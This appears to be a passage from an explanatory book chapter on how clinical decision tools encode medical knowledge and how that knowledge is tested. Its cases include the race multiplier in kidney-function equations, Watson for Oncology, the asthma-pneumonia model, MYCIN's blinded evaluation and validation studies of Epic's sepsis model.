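No single experiment exposed the problem. Anyone could read the multiplier in the equation, and some researchers objected early. *Critical analysis of the estimated glomerular filtration rate* describes studies from Brazil, where most people have both European and African ancestry and a yes-or-no question about race makes little sense. In the US, the pressure came from doctors and social scientists who were questioning the use of race in medicine generally. In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that its members spent ten months comparing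 the options on six criteria, including accuracy against measured GFR and the consequences for care. They recommended that all US laboratories switch immediately to a new equation:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

Scr is the creatinine level in milligrams per decilitre. κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. "Min" and "max" mean the smaller and the larger of the two values in brackets, so the estimate falls slowly as creatinine rises towards κ and steeply once creatinine passes κ.

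For an invented 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.69, the 2009 equation gives 18.0 if he is white and 20.9 if he is Black. The 2021 equation gives 19.1 in both cases. The new figure lies between the two old ones because the researchers refitted the whole equation without race instead of just deleting the multiplier. A Black man with these results now qualifies for waiting time, and a white man's kidneys appear slightly healthier than before.

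### The dispute over removing it

That second effect is one of the main objections to the new equation. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the old equation treated people equally because Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR received the same recommendations. He cites a projection that the new equation would remove the diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million non-Black adults.

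The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* compares two influential studies. Inker and colleagues, who developed the 2021 equation, found that it put patients in the correct stage of kidney disease about as often as before, though a modest bias remained. Hsu and colleagues found that leaving out race made the estimates more biased and less accurate, even after they accounted for other influences on creatinine. The review *CYSTATIN C* reports that the 2021 equation tends to overestimate GFR slightly in non-Black people and underestimate it in Black people.

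Those who wanted the multiplier removed answer that race is a social category and a poor substitute for anything biological. They also point out that Black Americans have high rates of kidney failure, and that overestimating their kidney function delays their referral to specialists and transplant centres.

The multiplier corrected a real average difference in some studies, but its explanation was unsupported and it had harmful effects. How much an error matters depends on the decision. An overestimate of GFR makes a patient start accruing waiting time for a transplant later, while an underestimate could lead a doctor to prescribe too little of a drug that the kidneys clear. The best solution may be to use a different cue. Inker's and Hsu's groups both favoured greater use of cystatin C, a blood protein that predicts GFR without adjustment for race.

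The size of the change also depends on who is tested. In a 2026 study of adults in Amsterdam, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*, the old and new equations agreed on whether a person had chronic kidney disease in about 99% of cases. Most people in a general population are far from the threshold. But at Mass General Brigham, a large US hospital group, removing race from the equation reclassified one in three Black patients, according to *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism*.

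The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US transplant rules, banned race-based estimates in July 2022. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to look for Black patients who had already lost waiting time. According to SRTR (2024), which analyses US transplant data, a patient qualified if their estimate was above 20 with the multiplier but would have been 20 or lower without it. The hospital could then backdate the patient's waiting time to the date of that result.

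By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had regained a median of 1.7 years. HealthDay reports that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. Nobody randomised hospitals to follow the policy, so other changes in transplant care may explain part of the increase.

Many patients could not benefit from the policy because the necessary records were missing. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues looked at 274 Black patients whom it might have helped. Of these, 109 regained time, an average of 2.7 years each, but the hospital could not find a suitable old laboratory result for another 104. A tool that stores only its final output creates the same problem. If the newborn unit later finds that its tool used a wrong probability, it will need the original colour, pulse and temperature entries to work out which babies received bad advice.

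The dispute has also reached the courts. In February 2026 a federal judge in Georgia allowed a Black veteran to sue the United Network for Organ Sharing over a delayed transplant, as Caulder (2026) reported in *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*.

### The X-ray grade for knee arthritis

The race multiplier was visible, but the standard grade for knee arthritis doesn't mention race, so its effect on Black patients was harder to see. Radiologists check an X-ray for changes such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, then give the knee a Kellgren-Lawrence grade from 0 to 4. Standardising the grade made sense because it gave doctors a shared measure of severity for deciding on treatments such as knee replacement. But its developers based it only on white patients in the 1950s, according to The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee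 Osteoarthritis*.

Black patients in the US often report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays look similar. If the X-ray grade captures all the damage that matters, the extra pain must come from something outside the knee, such as stress. In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues tested whether the grade instead misses damage that causes pain.

Researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on X-rays from 2,877 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* explains that the network learned to predict the pain score each patient had reported for the X-rayed knee. The researchers then tested it on 1,295 other people.

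Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap in pain between Black and other patients by 9%, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it by 43%, according to slides published by the National Academies. The network's score also explained twice as much of the pain gap between income groups as the grade did, and 3.6 times as much of the gap between education groups. The network's only information about a patient was the X-ray, so the researchers concluded that much of the unexplained pain came from the knee.

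More than half of the racial gap remained after this adjustment. Such a network might also detect a patient's race from the image and predict more pain for that reason. Anyone adopting its score should check that it predicts pain within each racial group as well as across them.

The likely harm was undertreatment. The researchers calculated that, among patients with severe pain, using the network's score instead of the grade would double the share of Black patients' knees eligible for surgery. They proposed the score as a possible aid to decisions about surgery. The calculation doesn't show how many of those patients an operation would help.

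If the network had been trained on radiologists' grades, the most obvious way to capture their expertise, even a perfect copy would have missed the same damage they did. Patients' own reports are subjective, but they are closer to what treatment is supposed to improve. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* mentions a similar problem with software that allocated health resources using patients' health costs, which could put Black patients at a disadvantage. Patients who struggle to see a doctor may have low health costs even when they are very ill.

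### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. In 2012 IBM arranged for doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a leading hospital in New York, to train it so that other hospitals could benefit from their expertise.

STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes internal IBM presentations from 2017, which give the main account of what went wrong. One or two doctors trained the system for each type of cancer, mostly on "synthetic" cases they had made up, and taught it the treatments they would choose. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many were needed.

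Memorial Sloan Kettering said that the developers had started with real historical cases but switched to invented patients because treatment standards changed too fast for old records to reflect them. Invented cases could also include treatment options that few of the hospital's own patients had received. These reasons are sensible, but using invented cases leaves the system dependent on the preferences of the one or two doctors who wrote the answers. Nigam Shah, a Stanford researcher, told STAT that customers were led to think they were getting the consensus of the whole hospital.

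According to the presentations, some of the advice departed from widely used US guidelines. Doctors in other countries had also complained that the recommendations often didn't suit their patients. A preference that is reasonable in New York can be poor advice in a hospital with different drugs, budgets or patients.

In a more dangerous error, the system recommended chemotherapy together with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug's label warns that it can cause fatal bleeding. The presentations did not mention harm to any patient, and Memorial Sloan Kettering believed that this recommendation came up during testing, according to Advisory Board (2018). STAT's account does not explain how the error arose. The doctors' cases may have shown when to use the drug but included too few patients who should not have it.

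IBM's deputy chief health officer, Andrew Norden, had collected the complaints in the presentations. He suggested either using more cases, with a statistician setting the minimum number, or starting from standard guidelines, adapting them to each location, and labeling Memorial Sloan Kettering's own approaches separately. The labels would have let doctors elsewhere see which advice reflected that hospital's preferences. STAT could not establish whether IBM adopted either suggestion, but the company said it had issued 11 software updates in a year and added national guidelines for several cancers.

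### The model that learned asthma was protective

Watson's developers could have avoided some of these problems by using real patients' records, but those can mislead in other ways. In the mid-1990s, researchers in the US used hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One program in the project learned readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

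The researchers doubted the rule and raised it with the project's doctors at their next meeting, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma such a serious risk in pneumonia that patients with both usually went straight to hospital, often to intensive care. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that this treatment worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) noted in a talk that patients with asthma may also have sought help sooner.

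So the records were accurate, but the rule would have been dangerous because of how the hospital planned to use it. A tool that sent patients with asthma home as "low risk" would have taken away the treatment that made their risk low. Caruana (2022) points out that the same model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the care patients normally receive.

The usual test of accuracy could not have exposed the problem. Researchers test a model on patients they left out of its training, but doctors had treated those patients the same way, so a model that predicted fewer deaths among people with asthma would have been accurate for the test patients too.

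The project's most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression. It had learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could find the weight for asthma and change it. They assumed that the network had learned the same pattern, and they knew ways to correct that, but they worried that it might also have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

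Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed data from 14,199 of the patients using a readable model. It adds up a separate curve for each measurement, plus a few terms for pairs of measurements. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so on these data the researchers did not have to give up accuracy for readability.

The asthma pattern reappeared, and the curves showed similar ones. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, perhaps because those patients received earlier or more intensive care too. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, meaning staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal.

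A clinician can repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. But deleting it implies that asthma makes no difference, which the doctors did not believe, and redrawing it requires knowing the size of the increase, which can't be estimated from the records. It would be unethical to withhold treatment from patients with asthma to measure it, so the model has to rely on expert judgment.

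The newborn unit could easily have the same problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12% of babies with a long-term feeding line would have a confirmed infection if staff treated them like other babies. Staff know the danger and start antibiotics at the first doubt, so only 3% of these babies have a confirmed infection. The rate across the whole unit is 5%, so a model trained on the records would treat a feeding line as protective. If the tool then advised staff to worry less about these babies, their infection rate would rise again.

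### How knowledge goes out of date

A correct rule can also become wrong within a few years because treatments, patients or the evidence have changed. The probabilities behind it can shift too, for example if a hospital starts to admit sicker babies. IBM's presentations listed Watson's faults, including that it was slow to take in new research and guidelines.

A rule may stay in use in some places even after experts agree to drop it. McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity* that health systems have adopted the 2021 kidney equation unevenly. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and US pharmacy organisations were still calling for a nationwide move to race-free estimates in decisions about medicines. Kidney function affects transplant listing, drug doses and predictions of heart disease, so an organisation that replaces the equation has to find every tool that uses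 its result.

Old rules also survive in the data that developers use to train new tools. *Enhancing end-stage renal disease outcome prediction* describes a model built on records from 2009 to 2018. Its developers mainly used the 2009 equation because doctors relied on it at the time. This is a fair way to reconstruct what doctors knew, but it also builds the race multiplier into the model's data on who was ill. The developers repeated their analysis with the 2021 equation to see what changed. Without that step, a hospital that had stopped using the old equation in its laboratory could reintroduce it through a new prediction tool.

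Language models are especially likely to preserve discarded rules, because they learn from decades of text written before the rules changed. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked four commercial chatbots nine questions, five times each. When asked how to calculate estimated GFR, both ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes used race in their answers, although the question had not mentioned it. Some answers repeated the claim about muscle mass. For lung capacity, the chatbots gave race-based answers only when the question mentioned race. The answers also varied between attempts, so a developer who tried each question once could have missed the problem.

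Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured the multiplier in three models without asking the models about it. They used what amounts to judgment analysis. They invented 20,000 patients who varied in age, sex, creatinine and race, had each model estimate every patient's GFR, and fitted an equation of the CKD-EPI form to the estimates.

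| Source of the estimates | Multiplier for Black patients |
| --- | --- |
| 2009 equation | 1.159 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |
| 2021 equation | None |

GPT-4 almost exactly reproduced the discarded multiplier, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used a larger one than the 2009 equation did. Newer models have since replaced all three and may behave differently. The method is still useful because a model could state the 2021 equation correctly when asked, yet continue to give Black patients higher estimates. It is safer for a hospital to calculate GFR with ordinary code that uses the current equation.

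Developers can make old rules easier to find by storing each one with its source, its date, the reason for it and a list of the tools that depend on it. MYCIN's developers eventually recorded most of this. The reason is particularly useful. If a kidney tool's developers had recorded "greater muscle mass" as the reason for the multiplier, a reviewer could have looked for the evidence and asked why the tool didn't measure muscle instead.

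### Signs that a rule is wrong

These cases suggest six types of error, each with a sign that a team can look for:

| Type of error | Example | Sign that reveals it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False belief | Muscle mass as the reason for the race multiplier | Nobody can produce good evidence for the stated reason |
| One centre's preference | Watson's advice from one or two doctors per cancer | Guidelines or experts elsewhere recommend something different |
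| Wrong target | An X-ray grade used as the measure of a painful knee | Patients with the same score differ in the outcome that matters |
| Missing context | Bevacizumab for a man with severe bleeding | The advice conflicts with a warning or another fact in the record |
| Treatment mistaken for low risk | Asthma and pneumonia | A known danger appears to protect patients |
| Outdated rule | The 2009 multiplier in a language model | Current guidance gives a different answer for the same patient |

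One rule can belong in several rows. The race multiplier, for example, began with a false belief and later became an outdated rule. Some signs are also easier for a team to spot than others. A doctor reading a list of rules may notice that asthma seems protective, but to find out that an X-ray grade misses painful damage, somebody has to compare the grade with what patients report.

Some surprising rules are correct, and a team that deleted them all would have lost some of the neonatal nurses' cues. The pneumonia researchers took a good approach. They asked the doctors how the pattern could have arisen and learned that it came from the treatment.

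The same questions apply to pallor, the newborn tool's main cue. If the nurse learned to spot pallor mostly in babies with light skin, the tool may miss it in babies with darker skin, even though the team defined it by the lips and gums. Reading the rule would not reveal this mistake, so the team would have to check whether, among babies whom staff had recorded as "not pale", infection was more common in those with darker skin.

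## Testing the encoded knowledge before it is used on patients

The newborn tool now has rules, probabilities and a threshold, any of which may be wrong. The hospital can look for mistakes with a series of tests that starts with the rules alone and ends on the ward. The early tests take minutes and the later ones take months, so the hospital should fix any contradictions in the program before asking eight specialists to judge it.

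### Checking the rules against each other

A computer can find some errors without any patients. In the early 1980s a Stanford team was building ONCOCIN, a system that advised on chemotherapy, and wrote a second program to check its rules. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, describe how it worked. The checker gathered all the rules that set the same value, such as the dose of one drug, and listed every combination of their conditions. It then looked for four faults:

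- Conflict: two rules apply to the same patient and give different answers.
- Redundancy: two rules apply to the same patient and give the same answer.
- Subsumption: two rules give the same answer, but one has extra conditions, so whenever it applies the other does too.
- Missing rule: no rule covers a particular combination.

For one drug, the table had eight combinations of blood counts, treatment cycle and recent radiation. The checker found a redundant pair of rules, a conflicting pair and two combinations with no rule. Over the whole project, it found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked.

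Someone still has to read the list, because only a conflict is certain to be a mistake. Some combinations that no rule covers can't occur (Suwa and colleagues mention alcoholic infants), and an expert may have written overlapping rules deliberately so that an extra finding adds weight. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes a later program that also looked for circular rules and for parts of rules that were unreachable or dead ends.

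Suppose the team on the newborn unit adds a rule to call the doctor when a pale baby stops fussing, but no screen lets a nurse enter fussing. The rule can never apply, yet anyone reading the knowledge base would think the tool covered this case. A checker would catch that error, but it would not flag a rule telling staff to ignore fever unless another rule contradicted it.

### Written cases with agreed answers

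The team needs cases with known answers to find rules that are consistent but wrong. EMYCIN, a general version of MYCIN's software, let developers store cases with their correct conclusions. It could rerun these cases and show why the system had reached a wrong conclusion or failed to reach the right one. Rerunning the whole set after every change shows whether a fix has caused errors elsewhere.

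The most useful test cases lie on the boundaries. For the newborn tool, these would include temperatures recorded as 36.4°C, 36.5°C and "not measured", a pulse exactly at the limit, and a baby uncovered 59 or 61 minutes ago. A temperature of 35.95°C would have exposed the overlap in Neotree's definitions. Several clinicians should answer each case separately before they discuss it. If they still disagree afterwards, the team should store every answer they consider acceptable, so that the tool doesn't fail a case for making a reasonable choice.

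The team should also hide some cases from whoever writes the rules. Developers who adjust a tool until it passes 50 cases still know little about how it will handle a new one. Even a long list of test cases includes only situations that somebody thought of. Suwa and colleagues warn that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee a knowledge base is free of errors.

### The blinded evaluation of MYCIN

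Agreed answers are hard to find when good doctors treat the same patient differently. MYCIN's developers had this problem in an early evaluation on blood infections, where the judges disagreed about the best treatment. The judges also knew which advice came from the program. The developers hid the source of the advice in the next evaluation, which was published in 1979 and is described by Yu, Fagan and colleagues in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*.

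To test MYCIN, a physician unfamiliar with its methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. The task was to choose drugs before the laboratory had identified the organism. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a specialist in training, a resident and a medical student each prescribed for all ten patients from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment that the patients had received. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then rated the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, without being told that some came from a computer.

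| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases that most judges found acceptable (out of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Specialist in training | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

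MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, but the developers needed to show only that it could keep up with specialists. Its score of 65% would have looked poor without the scores of the human specialists, whom the judges also rated without knowing who they were.

All the marks were low, partly because the judges disagreed with one another. For one patient, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin. The other four judges wanted a second drug as well and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. A hospital that asked only one of these experts could have recorded either a success or a failure. Yu and colleagues had chosen hard cases and expected more agreement on routine ones.

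Agreement with experts and agreement with outcomes also gave different rankings. The two highest-rated faculty specialists each failed to cover the responsible organism in one case, while the lowest-rated one covered it in every case. But outcomes alone are a poor standard too. The patients' own doctors covered every organism, partly by giving more drugs, and in six cases they prescribed two or three where one or none would have been enough. Similarly, a newborn tool that recommended testing every baby would never miss an infection, but it would recommend needless tests. Expert judges can object to such tests, and outcomes can reveal a mistake that all the experts share, so the hospital needs both measures and should report them separately.

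Researchers still use blinded panels. In *Comparison of OneChoice AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Recommendations with Infectious Disease Specialists*, a 2026 study from Peru, doctors agreed with the software's first choice of antibiotic about half the time. When they differed, a blinded panel usually preferred the software's choice. The researchers caution that this does not show the software is better overall. The panel judged only the disagreements, so it would not have seen cases where a doctor and the software chose the same bad drug.

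### How many cases are enough

MYCIN missed no treatable organism in ten cases, which sounds reassuring until one works out what else could produce that result. If a tool makes a dangerous error in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is:

P(no errors) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A tool with a true error rate of 26% still has about a 5% chance of getting through ten test cases without a mistake.

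If the true rate of dangerous errors is 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A team that runs 300 cases and sees no dangerous error can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. In a newborn unit that assesses 2,000 babies a year, a 1% rate would mean 20 dangerous errors a year. The upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of cases run without a dangerous error, so getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such cases.

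This arithmetic assumes that the cases are a random sample of the patients the tool will be used on, which handwritten cases never are. The team also has to count only the patients whom the feared error could harm. If the error can harm only infected babies, then 300 babies at the invented 5% base rate provide only 15 relevant cases, and 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. To test the tool on 300 infected babies, the hospital would need the records of about 6,000 babies.

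### Past records and the Epic sepsis model

Hospital records can supply those numbers, but they can also be very misleading, as one sepsis model shows. Epic, which sells electronic record systems, released the model in 2018. It repeatedly scored adult patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, well below the figure Epic had reported and not far above 0.5, which is no better than guessing. At the hospital's alert setting, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while flagging 18% of all stays. An alert might have helped 183 patients in the 6,971 flagged stays, or about one in 38, because they had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly.

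Epic had used a different definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which define sepsis and its onset imprecisely.

### Scoring only the predictions that come early enough

The timing mattered even more than the definition. Doctors often start treating sepsis before a patient meets the formal criteria, and the model's inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who has already ordered them learns nothing new from a high score.

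Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for this using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They took the earliest order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, that order came before the patient met the criteria. They then calculated the model's accuracy three times, excluding more of the later scores each time.

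| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the clinician's first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model looked excellent when it got credit for repeating what clinicians already suspected, and no better than guessing when it didn't.

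Part of the fall occurs because less information is available early in a stay. To allow for this, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but no clinicians' orders. Under the stricter test its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So the lack of early data may account for more than half of the drop in Epic's AUC, and the rest suggests that Epic's model had been picking up clinicians' suspicions. Epic replied that other organisations had reported benefits to patients from using the model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Whether patients benefit is a separate question from accuracy, and it can't be answered from past records.

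The newborn unit could run the same test by discarding everything recorded after the nurse called the doctor. Even that may be too late, so the cut-off should be the first thing a worried nurse does differently, such as taking an extra pulse reading.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. When they counted only predictions made before the clinician's first order, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so the new version passes the test that the old one failed. False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. That threshold was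 a score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get very different results.

### Choosing the reference standard

All these figures depend on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored the second version against three standard definitions, using the same 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals.

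| Definition | Main use | Visits that counted as sepsis | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reports on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise any of the three, so before it sees the results, the hospital should choose the definition closest to the decision the tool supports.

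Even a respected definition can put the onset at the wrong time. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed 153 clinicians using written versions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the model's warning typically came 3.4 hours before that point, at the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms. The two studies covered different patients, and clinicians may be quicker to treat in a survey than on a ward. Still, an alert that comes before the patient meets the definition can come after a doctor would have started treatment.

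Sepsis-3 also counts a patient only if somebody ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so a case that everyone missed is recorded as not having sepsis. The newborn unit would miss cases in the same way if it relied on blood tests alone. A better standard would be the judgment of a small panel that reviews each baby's record some days later, without seeing what the tool advised. The records would include a sample of babies nobody tested.

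### Running the tool silently

In silent running, the tool assesses real patients but nobody sees its advice, as in the Leeds experiment of 1971. Wong and colleagues couldn't do this in their 2026 study because their hospitals were already using the alerts. They acknowledge that the alerts may have prompted some of the orders that then counted as evidence of sepsis.

Dutta and colleagues ran the model silently, storing a score every 15 minutes. They report that it remained accurate when they removed predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. However, when they removed those made after the first lactate test, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The lower figure is still far better than guessing, but the drop suggests that some of the model's accuracy comes from predictions made after a clinician has started to worry.

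A silent run also shows how many alerts staff would face. The usual analysis uses only the highest score from each hospital stay, although a stay can produce hundreds. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version, without local adjustment, on 31,951 stays, judging it both by stay and hour by hour. The AUC was 0.86 by stay, with six false alerts for every true one, but only 0.62 hour by hour, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later correct ones. Dutta and colleagues got a much higher AUC, 0.84, for individual predictions from their locally trained version. The newborn unit should therefore test its own version, with any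 muting switched on, before relying on figures from elsewhere.

Silent running can't show whether nurses would follow the advice or whether babies would do better, which takes a trial with clinicians.

### Checking groups of patients separately

A tool can perform well on average but badly for one group of patients. Tuttle and colleagues compared three age groups and found the highest AUC, 0.87, in the youngest adults. But at the alert threshold, the model caught only 35% of sepsis cases in that group, compared with 67% in the oldest. It ranked young patients well by risk, but their scores rarely rose high enough to trigger an alert. The 35% is a rough estimate because the youngest group had only 54 cases. Even so, a team that compared only AUCs would have concluded that the model worked best in the youngest group, although it missed the largest share of cases there.

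An obvious check for the newborn tool is whether it works equally well on babies with lighter and darker skin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it finds 80 of 100 infected babies. That could be 70 of the 80 with lighter skin (88%) but only 10 of the 20 with darker skin (50%). The hospital should also compare the tool's results for premature and full-term babies, and for nights and days. For small groups, a reliable comparison may require several years of records or records from other hospitals.

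The reference standard can be biased in the same direction as the tool. If staff also overlook pallor in babies with darker skin, they will test fewer of these babies and confirm fewer infections, and the tool will appear to have missed fewer infections than it did. The panel's sample of untested babies therefore needs to include enough babies from each skin-tone group.

### Monitoring after launch

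A tool that passes every test can still go out of date. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the model's accuracy every week and saw no decline, but their study lasted less than six months.

Accuracy is harder to measure once staff act on the advice. If the newborn tool prompts early antibiotics and a baby never becomes seriously ill, the alert may look like a false alarm. Wong and colleagues note that this problem has no standard solution. They compared the rate of sepsis before and after the new version came into use, which would reveal a large change in how often clinicians diagnosed it. A hospital could also have a panel review a random sample of babies each month, regardless of what the tool advised.

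Missed infections are rare, so a fault could take months to show up in them. Simpler counts can reveal it sooner. Under the invented figures, the tool would recommend a test for 24% of babies at the 10% threshold. If that rises to 35% in a month, the unit may have admitted sicker babies, or a new monitor may be reading pulses too high. Staff should also track how often temperatures are missing and how often doctors reject the advice.

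The hospital should name someone who can switch the tool off, and set a date for reviewing every rule even if nothing seems wrong. A new guideline or a change in the record system should trigger an earlier review. After any change, the team can rerun the automatic checks and the stored cases in minutes, though a new threshold or cue probably needs another silent run. Old versions also need a retirement date. In August 2025, nearly three years after Epic released its second sepsis model, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first.

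## Presenting advice so that clinicians can use it and reject it

Even after every test, the newborn tool will sometimes be wrong. The night nurse has to be able to use its good advice and reject its bad advice, which depends partly on what the screen shows. For a pale baby with a fast pulse, it could show an answer, such as "call the doctor". It could show an objection to the nurse's own plan, such as that a baby who is "just cold" shouldn't have a normal temperature. Or it could show evidence for one step of the reasoning, such as the 28% chance of infection in babies with both signs, and leave the decision to the nurse.

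### From oracle to critic

Miller (2010), one of the developers of INTERNIST-1, recalls in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that a consultation took 60 to 90 minutes. The doctor had to translate the patient's findings into the program's vocabulary, type them in and wait for the program's diagnosis. Miller and Masarie (1990) argued in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* that this ambitious model, in which the program makes the diagnosis, was part of the reason so few doctors had accepted diagnostic programs. The team had come to realise that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard, and that most need help with only one part of the diagnosis.

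Their next program, QMR, used the same knowledge base but worked in seconds or minutes. A doctor could look up which findings best confirm a suspected disease, or enter a few puzzling findings together. Entering fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell level produced a ranked list of 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining at the top.

QMR could also criticise a diagnosis the doctor proposed. It listed the findings the diagnosis explained, the expected findings the patient didn't have, and the unmentioned findings worth checking next. If the newborn tool worked this way, a nurse could enter "just cold" for a pale baby. The tool would show that cold explains the pallor, that the baby's temperature is normal, though a cold baby's should be low, and that nobody has recorded whether the baby was uncovered. The nurse would see the weak points in that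 explanation and could check them at the bedside.

INTERNIST-1's failure to spread is only weak evidence against giving doctors answers. The program was slow, and doctors could run it only through a computing facility at Stanford. A doctor can now paste notes into a language model and get a diagnosis in seconds. But the doctor still knows things about the patient that the model doesn't, and an answer on its own gives the doctor no obvious place to add them.

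Criticism has a limit too, because it works only once the nurse has noticed something and formed a plan.

### Evidence for one step at a time

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, the study of sepsis treatment, looked at the third role in detail. Its "cues" are AI-generated information on a screen, not signs in a patient. The researchers followed six intensive care teams on their morning rounds, then had 25 doctors in specialist training think aloud about four complicated sepsis patients, three with some kind of AI display and one without. The displays drew on the 100 most similar patients in old records and together showed eight kinds of information, including unusual features of the case, the patient's risk, what other doctors had done and a recommended plan.

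The doctors rarely adopted a recommendation that conflicted with their own first assessment. All six who saw advice to take one patient off a second blood-pressure drug agreed with it, but most of the doctors who didn't see the advice were also considering this.

Simply mentioning an option made doctors much more likely to consider it. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* describes a man in his 70s who probably had too much fluid in his body. Every display for him mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw one of these displays, 12 considered diuretics, and nine of those 12 gave them. Only one of the six doctors without a display considered them.

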